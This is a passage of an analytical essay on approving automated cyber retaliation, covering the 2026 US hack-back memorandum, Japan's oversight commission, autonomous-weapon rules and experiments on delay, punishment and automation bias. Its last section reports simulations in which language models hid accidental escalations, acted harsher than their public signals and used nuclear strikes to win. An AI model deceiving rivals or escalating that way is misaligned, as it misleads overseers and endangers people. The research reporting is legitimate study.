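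Uncertain liability may also affect which companies take part. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, argues that executives of companies that can operate at scale are unlikely to accept such poorly defined risks. If he is right, the programme may have to rely on smaller specialist firms, which the memorandum explicitly welcomes. Some of these firms may be very skilled, but they would have less money to compensate a hospital.

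### Wrong targets and slow approvals

Some critics of the memorandum worry most that the programme will retaliate against the wrong people, while others worry most that approvals will come too late to be useful.

The first group has good evidence that criminals and states are hard to separate, particularly in Russia. In 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and protecting criminal hackers who had broken into Yahoo. One of the hackers also broke into other systems for his own profit. The US Treasury has said Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the criminal group Evil Corp, also worked for the FSB. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that determining a hacker's exact relationship with the Russian government is "often impossible". He warned that the consequences would be much greater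 if a company accidentally struck Russian intelligence officers.

The attribution problem extends beyond Russia. eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* quotes Nick Carr of Microsoft as saying that people are regularly wrong about who was behind important criminal incidents. Criminals also work through hijacked servers, so a company that correctly identifies the group may still damage someone else's machine.

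Companies that take part may themselves become targets. According to Crowell & Moring, when the FBI acted against Flax Typhoon, a group of China-based hackers, the group flooded the FBI's systems with traffic and stopped only when it realised whom it was attacking. A private firm could not count on the attackers stopping. The law firm Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* adds that poorly monitored operations could escalate the cyber campaigns that hostile states run with criminals.

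The case for acting anyway starts with the size of the problem. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) reports that American consumers lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and blames this partly on a lack of meaningful consequences for the criminals. The figure does not show how much of that loss the programme would prevent. Justin Sherman, who runs a cyber research firm, accepts that companies with incomplete information will sometimes be wrong. But he told Defense One that uncertainty about Russian hackers should not stop the United States from acting, and that its assumptions about restraint are overdue for review.

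Daniel sees an advantage in the ambiguity. If the United States damages a criminal group that Russia secretly protects, Russia can either stay silent and let the group suffer or object and reveal the connection. This clever use of the presumption works only if the target really is a criminal group, and it assumes that Russia would object in words rather than strike back.

*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that separating state groups from criminal ones could take months of intelligence work, and that the opportunity to act may pass in the meantime. But it overstates the restriction when it describes the memorandum as forbidding action against all state-associated groups. A group with some state connections is still a permitted target, so officials may not need to work out every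 relationship before they approve an operation. The argument about delay applies better to groups that may be wholly state-run, and to the separate work of finding out who owns a server.

Slow approval is mainly a problem for interception, since retaliation can wait. A company trying to interrupt a theft would need an answer almost at once, and Daniel knows of no precedent for coordinating government decisions and company operations in near real time.

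CSIS proposes that the government draw up a list of permitted targets in advance and share the intelligence behind it with participating companies. Officials could then complete the slow process of attribution before anyone asks for approval. A list would help most against established groups that reuse their equipment. It would need frequent updates, because a server that belonged to criminals in June may belong to someone else in August. CSIS also suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. The government could hold the money for a while and return it if the wallet was wrongly seized, which it could not do with the contents of a destroyed database.

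### Japan's outside approver

Japan's parliament passed laws in May 2025 that allow the police, and in more serious cases the Self-Defense Forces, to enter and neutralise computers that attackers are using, including computers abroad. Before doing so, they must normally get approval from an independent oversight commission. If the computer is abroad, they must also consult the foreign minister. The Self-Defense Forces also need an order from the prime minister, who can give one when a highly organised attack from abroad threatens important systems and the police need the military's special capabilities.

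If there is no time to ask the commission, officers may act first and notify it afterwards. The commission can then review what they did, but by then any server they took down by mistake is already offline.

The commission's independence addresses a weakness in the American design. Both American directors belong to departments whose job is to fight cybercrime, and their programme will probably look more successful if they approve more operations. A commission that does not run the operations has less reason to approve them. But it may know less about the attackers, and it has to rely on evidence from the agency that wants to act.

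Japan's emergency exception also makes its scheme more useful for interception. If the hospital's server were attacking a Japanese power company and minutes mattered, the police could disable it without waiting for the commission's approval. But almost every automated attack looks urgent, so officers could come to treat the exception as the normal procedure, as governments could with urgent countermeasures. One test of the law will be how often the commission learns of an operation only afterwards.

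The Japanese police may act only where leaving the computer alone risks serious harm to life, health or property. The law therefore makes an exception for urgent responses but gives no authority for pure retaliation once an attack is over and no further harm threatens. The American memorandum has no such exception and doesn't rule out pure retaliation.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons

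The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons put the main approval much earlier. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. They approve a type of weapon and the conditions for its use but leave particular attacks to commanders, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

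Some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, including weapons that intercept attacks on a base or a crewed ship when the attacks are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. An operator must supervise these weapons, and their targets must be objects, not people. The exemption rests on the same argument about speed as Japan's emergency rule. A gun that shoots down a missile near a ship is also much less likely to hit a hospital than a program that follows an attack back to its apparent source.

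The directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, which may be its most important feature for software agents. Under the directive, a drone that selects and destroys a foreign data centre needs the senior review, but an agent that selects the same data centre and erases its disks does not. Other rules on military cyber operations still apply to the agent. The exclusion made more sense when malicious software usually did less harm than a bomb, and it makes less sense if a hospital depends on the data centre.

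A cyber scheme could usefully copy the directive's provision that an autonomous weapon should complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, should stop or ask for further instructions. The 2026 memorandum imposes a similar duty on companies, but only once they have discovered the problem, whereas a limit inside the agent would work even if nobody at the company was watching.

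Governments have promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, despite their countries' rivalry, Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Their statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, though breaking it openly would be embarrassing.

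Human control does not guarantee a good decision. A president who has six minutes to respond to a warning is formally in control, even if the warning is false and an adviser's screen shows a recommendation to launch. The commitments also neither require nor rule out a delay. Winnefeld's plan, in which a president orders a response that begins hours later, seems to satisfy them because a person makes the decision and can cancel it, but an order to launch immediately seems to satisfy them too.

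### Baldoni's line between one's own systems and everyone else's

The schemes so far mostly divide responses by who carries them out or how destructive they are. *Fighting AI with AI* (2026), by Roberto Baldoni, a former head of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, divides them by whose systems they affect. It proposes that governments authorise some responses in advance, so that companies and their defensive agents can carry them out at machine speed. These must be narrow and reversible, and affect only systems the company controls. Examples are revoking access, isolating a machine and suspending an AI agent that the company hosts. Entering an adversary's systems, or those of a third country, would require government authorisation.

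The logistics firm's agent could therefore block the hospital's server without asking anyone, but could not enter it. The rule is easy to build into software because the agent only needs to know which systems belong to the firm. It does not need to know the attacker's identity or intent, which are the facts an attacker can most easily disguise. If the agent blocks the wrong server, the firm can unblock it and apologise.

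Baldoni uses Microsoft's response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as an example of what a company can do without breaking into an attacker's systems. Hours before the invasion, Microsoft detected destructive software in Ukrainian networks, warned the government and sent out new protections through its own security service. Ukraine also moved important government data to commercial cloud servers abroad. Microsoft could act quickly because it was using its own products to protect its customers.

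The line is less clear for a large cloud company, which controls computers that thousands of other organisations depend on. If the hospital rents its server from the company, the company can suspend that server without leaving its own systems. The hospital's protection is then Baldoni's requirement that measures be narrow and reversible, and "reversible" has to cover the consequences as well as the technical change. The company can restore a suspended server in a second, but a patient who missed treatment in the meantime may not recover.

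A company could also retaliate without entering another network. Suspending a customer's account while it is sending out attacks is containment, but keeping it closed for a year as punishment is retaliation. Baldoni's advance permission should therefore expire when the danger ends. After that, a human decision under ordinary contract law seems more suitable.

A victim also can't stop a few kinds of attack from its own side, such as the flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked machines that concerned Kesan and Hayes. Under Baldoni's rule, a government has to approve any action against those machines, and the victim suffers until it answers, even if that takes a day. A government could reduce the problem by keeping officials on duty around the clock, or by approving a narrow class of harmless commands in advance, as the court did in the Coreflood case. Neither solution requires giving a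 company's agent a general right to strike back.

### When approval and action are far apart

All these schemes assume that an approver knows what they are approving. That becomes less likely as time passes between the approval and the act. Suppose the directors approve an operation against a server on Monday, and an agent carries it out the following Monday. If the criminals have a 10 percent chance of leaving the server each day, the chance that they are still there when the agent acts is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. The directors' decision may have been correct when they made it, but the hospital may have taken over the server on Thursday.

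A 72-hour wait should come before the approval is signed, so that people have time to gather evidence. If it comes afterwards, the evidence can go out of date, so the wait should end with a second check. The published memorandum sets no expiry date for approvals. The procedures could set one, and could require the company to confirm immediately before acting that the group still controls the server.

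Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that existing technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not whose legal authority it was acting under or whether that authority was valid. They propose registering each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation that could revoke its authority. Software would check that authority at the time of each act, under the law then in force. This would catch an expired or cancelled approval, but not a false belief about who owns the server unless somebody had updated the record.

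A long gap also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, call this "temporal displacement" and warn that a commander who authorised an autonomous system can later deny knowing what it would do. The state is still responsible for the acts of its military, but it is less certain whether the commander is personally guilty of a crime. In the *Blaškić* case, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior could be liable only if he had information that put him on notice of offences, and that knowing of some risk was not enough. The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter on military commanders because it also covers what they should have known. But an agent may finish its attack before it produces any information that would warn its commander.

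Malik and colleagues propose that governments report to a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that could affect civilians. The report would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that somebody had assessed proportionality. Committee members could question the officials who did the assessment, on the theory that it is harder to maintain a false story under questioning than to write a misleading summary. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this theory in secret oversight.

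The proposal would make American practice much stricter. US law requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive military operations, mainly attempts to kill or capture particular people. For offensive military cyber operations, the reporting law cited in the proposal requires only a briefing every three months. An agent could be authorised, attack and draw a counterattack many times before the next briefing. The August memorandum does not fill this gap for the new programme. Its first status report is due by 8 February 2027 and goes to two White House officials. CSIS notes that it is not yet clear which congressional committees will be in charge.

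Other democracies would find the proposal even harder to adopt. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six countries and concluded that only the US intelligence committees, if any, could lawfully receive such a report today, and only for covert action by intelligence agencies. Britain and Australia give their committees considerable access to secrets, but their laws exclude ongoing operations. Canada, which is not one of the six, offers a possible compromise. A minister there can block a review of a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

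A report to a committee would leave a record outside the executive of who authorised the agent and on what assumptions, though it would not save the hospital from a strike planned for the same afternoon. Malik and colleagues exempt purely defensive systems, so a government could avoid reporting by describing a retaliating agent as defensive. The exemption would be harder to abuse if it covered only agents that stay within their owner's systems, which is the limit Baldoni sets.

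## Experiments on people: delay, doubt and trust in machine advice

Approval schemes are based on the assumption that a person who has time to think, sees the evidence and receives a machine's recommendation will decide better than the machine would alone. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this assumption. Most of their participants were students or members of the public who played games for a few euros or responded to an imagined crisis, so the results are only a rough guide to how a head of security or a general would behave.

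### Waiting before taking revenge

Most experiments on delayed revenge use the ultimatum game, in which one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people typically reject offers of less than 20 percent of the total, according to *The Effects of Intrapersonal Anger and Its Regulation in Economic Bargaining*. The paper treats rejection as retaliation because the responder gives up money to punish the proposer. If the logistics firm disabled the hospital's server, it would also be accepting a loss in order to punish.

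Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students at Maastricht University play the game once, in pairs, for 10 euros. In half of the pairs, the responder decided as soon as they saw the offer and then filled in a questionnaire. In the other half, the responder saw the offer but filled in the questionnaire before deciding, which delayed the decision by about ten minutes. The delay raised the acceptance rate from zero to 66 percent for 1-euro offers and from 16 to 75 percent for 2-euro offers. It made no significant difference for higher offers.

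That is a very large effect for such a short wait, but it is based on few decisions. Each version of the game had only 42 responders, and the result depends only on those who received a low offer.

The delay also made a very unfair offer more profitable than an equal split. A proposer who offered 1 euro earned nothing if the responder decided at once, but about 6 euros on average (two thirds of 9) if the responder had to wait. An equal split earned 5. All the players had read the rules beforehand, and proposers made somewhat lower offers when the responder would have to wait, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An attacker that knows its victim must wait before retaliating might similarly expect to gain from attacking.

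A longer wait had a much weaker effect in an internet experiment with 1,250 participants. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, let proposers offer either an equal split or 2 units out of 10. Responders learned only after deciding that they could change their decision 24 hours later. One version of the experiment paid 1 euro in cash per unit, and the other paid one ticket per unit, also worth 1 euro on average, in a lottery with prizes of 500 euros.

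In the cash version, 94 responders received the unfair offer. At first 40 of them rejected it, and a day later 37 still did, so the delay made almost no difference. In the lottery version, rejections fell from 31 out of 112 to 23, as eleven people switched to accepting and three switched to rejecting. That fall is significant on the one-sided test Oechssler and colleagues used (p = 0.029), but a two-sided test would give 0.057, just above the usual cut-off. One player attributed the original rejection to "my desire to pay player A back". Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off reduces rejections when people think the stakes are high. However, the stakes in a lottery are very different from those in a war or a hospital, so the pattern may not hold there.

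The two experiments differ in many ways, including when responders made their decisions. Grimm and Mengel's responders decided only after the wait, while Oechssler and colleagues' responders had already decided and had to reverse themselves to change their answer. Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to contradict themselves. If that explains part of the gap, the firm should ask its head of security for a single decision on Friday rather than a decision on Tuesday and a confirmation on Friday.

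Waiting a few seconds does not seem to make people more willing to accept very unfair offers. In *Fast to Forgive, Slow to Retaliate*, Ferguson, Maltby and colleagues (2014) showed 204 students 64 offers in the ultimatum game and made them wait 1, 2, 8 or 15 seconds before answering. Longer waits did not change how often the students rejected offers of 10, 20 or 30 percent. They made students slightly more likely to reject offers of 40 percent, so people may let a small slight pass unless they have time to dwell on it. A confirmation screen with a ten-second countdown is therefore unlikely to stop an angry strike. Ferguson and colleagues described the results of eight earlier studies of timing in the game as mixed, since some found more acceptance after longer delays and others found no effect.

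What people do during a delay may matter as much as how long it lasts. *Retribution and emotional regulation* (Wang, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments in which delays generally reduced punishment by reducing negative emotions. After a delay, people who had worked on a distracting task punished less, but people who had brooded on their feelings punished more. A delay made no difference to people who had tried to see the situation differently. Grimm and Mengel's questionnaire was a distraction, which may help explain why ten minutes had such an effect. A head of security could easily be angrier after 72 hours of reading damage reports and answering furious customers.

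Delay does not seem to make people less responsive to others in general. In *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013) found fewer rejections after a delay in the ultimatum game, but no effect of delay in the investment game, where the second player can reward the first for trusting them.

### What a delay does for a person and for a machine

In all these ultimatum games, the responder knows how unfair the offer was and has no reason to doubt who made it. Waiting brings no new information, so any change of mind comes from the responder. The logistics firm, however, has reason to wait because it can gather evidence that helps it punish the guilty and spare the innocent. Cooling off reduces retaliation against both. If the hospital's own people did order the attack, a calmer head of security is less likely to strike back at them, so the threat of retaliation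 deters less.

Some of this effect probably carries over to a person who approves a machine's strike, since anyone who has lost data or colleagues to an attack has reason to be angry and may calm down. But a responder pays for revenge personally, whereas an approver spends an employer's money and may never be harmed by a counterattack. An approver also has superiors, who may reward caution or may want retaliation.

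The attacker's identity could matter too. People reject far fewer unfair offers when they believe a computer made them, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. An approver might therefore feel less vengeful towards an AI agent than towards a human hacker, at least until they learn which company runs the agent.

None of this applies to the machine. A program that calculates a 0.94 probability of guilt on Tuesday will calculate the same figure from the same evidence on Friday. A language model trained on human writing may well produce vengeful text, but delay does not make its output less vengeful unless something new is added to its input.

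### Punishing on unreliable evidence

Economists have studied punishment under doubt with the public-goods game. Each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by keeping their money. In many versions, members can then pay to reduce the earnings of anyone who gave too little. This option usually raises contributions when everyone can see accurately who gave what.

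In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) gave players inaccurate information about what the others had contributed. Players were very willing to punish even when the information fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Once the errors were more than trivial, punishment could not produce high contributions, and it left groups worse off than groups that could not punish. Grechenig and colleagues suggest that when information is poor, it is probably best to prevent sanctions, for example by requiring a high standard of proof.

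Neither more practice nor harsher punishment solves the problem. In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) had groups play for many rounds, with records that sometimes showed a contribution as a refusal. When the records were accurate, groups did better when more severe punishment was available. When the records were unreliable, groups with an ordinary punishment option did worse than groups with none, even in the long run. Groups with a severe option did roughly as well as those with none, because punishment raised contributions but its cost used up the gain.

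Punishment stays wasteful partly because, as a deterrent works better, a larger share of the remaining punishments falls on innocent people. Suppose 80 people in 100 contribute and the record wrongly shows one contribution in ten as a refusal. Then 20 people refuse and another 8 appear to, so 29 percent of the apparent offenders are innocent. If fear of punishment raises the number of contributors to 95, then only 5 people refuse, but an average of 9.5 others appear to, so 66 percent of the apparent offenders are innocent. Likewise, if real attacks become rarer and nobody updates a retaliating agent's estimate of how common they are, the agent will become overconfident that each new suspect is guilty.

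People who are punished may also retaliate. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let players punish those who had punished them, and they did so after about a quarter of punishments. Cooperative players became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. The game allowed only one round of counter-punishment, so it could not show how a longer feud would develop.

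Unlike those players, an automatic system would not be deterred from punishing free riders. This might keep cooperation going where people let it collapse, but it would also keep provoking counter-punishment. If the other side's system were automatic too, it would retaliate against every punishment, instead of one in four.

Players were more patient in a repeated game with errors. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their intended moves. When the payoffs made cooperation viable, the successful strategies did not punish a first defection, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. Ferguson and colleagues quote their conclusion that under uncertainty "it can be payoff-maximizing to be slow to anger and fast to forgive".

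This looks inconsistent with the readiness to punish that Grechenig and colleagues found. The difference may arise because punishing in the prisoner's dilemma means giving up cooperation with one's only partner, whereas in the public-goods game it means paying a small fee. If so, an agent is more dangerous when it can strike with almost no loss to its owner.

Letting a first defection pass is more forgiving than generous tit-for-tat, which forgives only some of the time. It works well when errors are isolated and each defection does limited harm. It is less suitable when a single attack can destroy a company, or when an attacker knows that the first attack will go unpunished. It also does little to protect the hospital if someone frames it repeatedly, because by the second or third attack the hospital looks like a repeat offender.

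### Automatic nuclear threats

The experiments on doubt count against quick retaliation. The best experimental evidence for it concerns commitment, the argument that a threat is easier to believe when nobody can back out of it. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this argument on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of parliament.

Everyone read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version people control the launch, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin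 has given the order, and in the automatic version they also confirm that the system is on.

Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened, which measures the threat's credibility. They also said whether they would support British military action, which measures the threat's effectiveness. The table shows how answers differed between the automatic and human-controlled versions.

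| Sample | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | Support for intervening | Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

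The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later surveys because a real system might include an override. The public still found the automatic threat more credible, but it no longer had a significant effect on their support for intervening. Even in the first survey, between 42 and 47 percent of respondents supported intervening under either kind of threat. The share who strongly opposed intervening rose from 10.9 to 20 percent when the threat was automatic.

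The members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, so automation did not make the threat more believable to the people closest to real decisions. But they were less willing to intervene when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest they may have been less sure of their estimates when facing a computer that nobody could reason with. Or an automated threat might give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The sample was small, so each politician read both versions, which makes a difference easier to detect but may also have revealed what the researchers were comparing.

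The answers about accidents further complicate the case for automation. In Baliga and colleagues' model, deterrence depends on how much an attack raises the attacker's risk of punishment. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk from intervening by about 12 points, but it also raised the perceived risk of a mistaken launch, even if NATO stayed out, by about 13. As far as the two answers are comparable, the gap between them did not widen, so by that model respondents had no more reason to comply than before. Yet they were more inclined to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident may push people to give in, although giving in would not switch the system off.

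The imaginary Putin was also using automation to keep territory he had just seized. A commitment that strengthens a defender's threat to retaliate can also strengthen an aggressor's. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the Soviet Union's semi-automatic launch system as a real precedent, but that system was meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes a third condition, in which Russia made only a vague threat. Explicit threats were more credible and more effective than the vague one, whether a human or a machine controlled the launch. A leader could therefore gain some credibility by making a threat explicit. The automatic threat also made the public more hostile to Russia and more supportive of military spending than the vague one did. It had no significant effect on either when compared with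 an explicit threat under human control.

In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe changes of 9 to 13 points as "meaningful but modest". They also discuss how a state would prove that its system was on, a problem their scenario assumed away. A government is unlikely to show an enemy the source code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automatic threats work, governments also have a reason to pretend that they have such systems. Schwartz and Horowitz think a threat may still have some effect if the other side believes it might be true, and they strongly advise against building the systems.

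A company would find it even harder to make such a threat believable, because it has no intelligence agencies to vouch for its system and can hardly advertise a plan to commit a crime. These surveys don't measure how a criminal gang would respond to automatic hack-back.

### Whether a person would catch the machine's mistake

Approval schemes depend on the approver noticing when the machine is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

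Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had ten seconds in the easier rounds and seven in the harder ones. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

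Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. For rounds with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI.

The cadets clearly did better, but the reason is uncertain. In the practice rounds the cadets averaged 77 percent, while the public averaged only 52 percent, barely above chance, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, but experience with AI had no significant effect in the same analysis, which makes it harder to credit the academy's AI training. The public had also taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most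 people had used a chatbot.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they interpret as a sign of distrust. The figure probably overstates distrust, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, and participants who were already right had no reason to switch. The number of rounds analysed is about what the design would produce if those rounds were included.

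The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was labelled as well tested, but in only 4.6 percent when it was labelled as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, so the label had no bearing on its accuracy. A supplier that described its agent as extensively tested could make approvers trust it more without making it any more accurate.

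*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the original survey of 9,000 adults, which supplied the comparison group. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore make an approver worse at the job, although the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

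These experiments probably underestimate automation bias in a real approval office. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an official who receives a finished proposal starts from the machine's conclusion. Participants also received wrong advice often enough to stay alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

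More importantly, the participants could check the advice in the easier rounds by looking at the aircraft. In the harder rounds one feature was hidden, and Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of the test because nobody could verify the answer. Approving a strike on the hospital is more like a harder round, because the head of security cannot tell from a screen whether the hospital's own staff ordered the attack and may have only the agent's summary to go on.

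A human approver can therefore be a real check under some conditions. The firm could show the head of security the raw evidence and ask for a written judgement before revealing the agent's recommendation. It could also provide a source of information that the agent does not control, such as a direct line to the hospital, and occasionally insert a false case to see whether anybody notices. If the head of security only reads the recommendation and clicks to approve, the record will show who approved the action, but the approval may not catch many mistakes. The experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they notice an attack that the machine has missed.

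### Credible threats and careful approvers

According to the research on automation, a threat may be more effective when nobody can stop it. But the research on delay and doubt supports making sure that somebody can, because angry people calm down if they have to wait, and groups that punish on poor evidence end up worse off. The firm cannot have the full benefit of both an unstoppable threat and the ability to stop it.

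The experiments suggest that the firm would lose fairly little deterrence by keeping the approver. Automation added about 12 points to the credibility of a threat in the first public survey and nothing measurable among the politicians. An attacker that would lose four times what it stands to gain holds back, by the formula used earlier, once it puts the chance of retaliation above 20 percent. An extra 12 points would deter an attacker that had put the chance at 10 percent, but not one that had put it at 5 percent. An attacker that had put it at 30 percent would already have held back. This assumes that criminals respond as British survey panels do, which nobody has shown.

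None of these experiments combines an automatic threat with doubt about who is to blame. In the Estonian scenario, the trigger was NATO's own attack on Russian forces, so it was obvious who was responsible. A useful next experiment would tell respondents that the automatic system sometimes misidentifies the attacker, and measure whether its threats still make them back down. It could also include a system that strikes automatically when the evidence is clear and never when it is ambiguous, the rule that worked best in Baliga and colleagues' model.

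## Experiments on language models: retaliation in games and simulated crises

If the logistics firm removed the human approver, a language model would probably decide whether to strike. In the most detailed experiment on how such models respond to attack, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in imaginary crises. The models played against each other and against copies of themselves, in 21 games with 329 turns in all.

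Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had moved, so a model could retaliate only on a later turn. The side that acted more harshly generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

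### Accidents that look deliberate

Some of the escalation in these games was accidental. When a model chose a nuclear action, the mildest of which was announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that choice with an action up to three steps harsher. The program told that model about the accident but showed its rival only the harsher action.

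Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose tactical nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and an accident turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament began as smaller actions that accidents escalated.

The prompts invited the models to consider telling the rival about an accident, but none did. Gemini, for example, planned to use its rival's mistaken impression that it was reckless to keep captured territory. Rivals treated accidents as deliberate. Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

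The rivals were more reasonable than that suggests. At the higher levels of escalation, 60 to 70 percent of Claude's actions were harsher than it had announced. The chance of an accident never exceeded 15 percent, so accidents can explain at most about a quarter of those actions. After one accident, Gemini noted that Claude had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is about 1 in 450. Gemini was therefore right about Claude's general behaviour, although it mistook this accident for a deliberate act. GPT-5.2 went well beyond its signals in only about 10 percent of turns, so its rivals had more reason to doubt that an unexpected escalation was deliberate.

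Payne's program also steered the models towards blaming each other. It gave each model a record of its rival's moves. If the rival made a large nuclear escalation that went beyond what it had signalled, the move could stay on that record for ten turns or more, under a heading that labelled it a significant past deception. The program didn't tell a model when its rival's escalation was an accident, so it presumably listed accidents there too. A model that called an accident a betrayal may have been repeating its prompt.

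The logistics firm could make the same mistake with its alerts. If its monitoring software reports an "attack by the hospital", the alert assigns blame before the agent looks at any evidence. "Destructive traffic from the hospital's address" would be accurate. The firm also shouldn't rely on the agent to report its own mistakes. Separate software could notify the hospital whenever the agent accesses the hospital's server.

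### Backing down under threat

The opponent de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions. After actual nuclear use, the rate was 18 percent in Payne's main analysis and 14 percent in a count of 28 cases. Opponents de-escalated after 27 percent of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", about the same rate as for nuclear-level actions in general.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents. But these figures cover only opponents already in a crisis, so they would miss threats that prevented an attack altogether. Without the rate of de-escalation after milder actions for comparison, they also don't show whether nuclear threats made opponents more or less likely to back down.

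The rules also discouraged retreat. A model that acted more mildly than its rival usually lost territory, and several scenarios included a warning that the country would lose its allies or its government if it showed weakness. Still, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, although some were purely symbolic. The mildest action any of them chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

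Whether two automated rivals escalate to war seems to depend on which models they run. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, the game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for all 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. The evidence is thin because each pairing played only one game, but it suggests that automating both sides does not always lead to a flash war.

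### What deadlines did

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Counting its open-ended game against itself, it used nuclear weapons in one of five open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mining rights, it reasoned that it was behind, had no turns left to recover, and would certainly lose unless it used nuclear weapons. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

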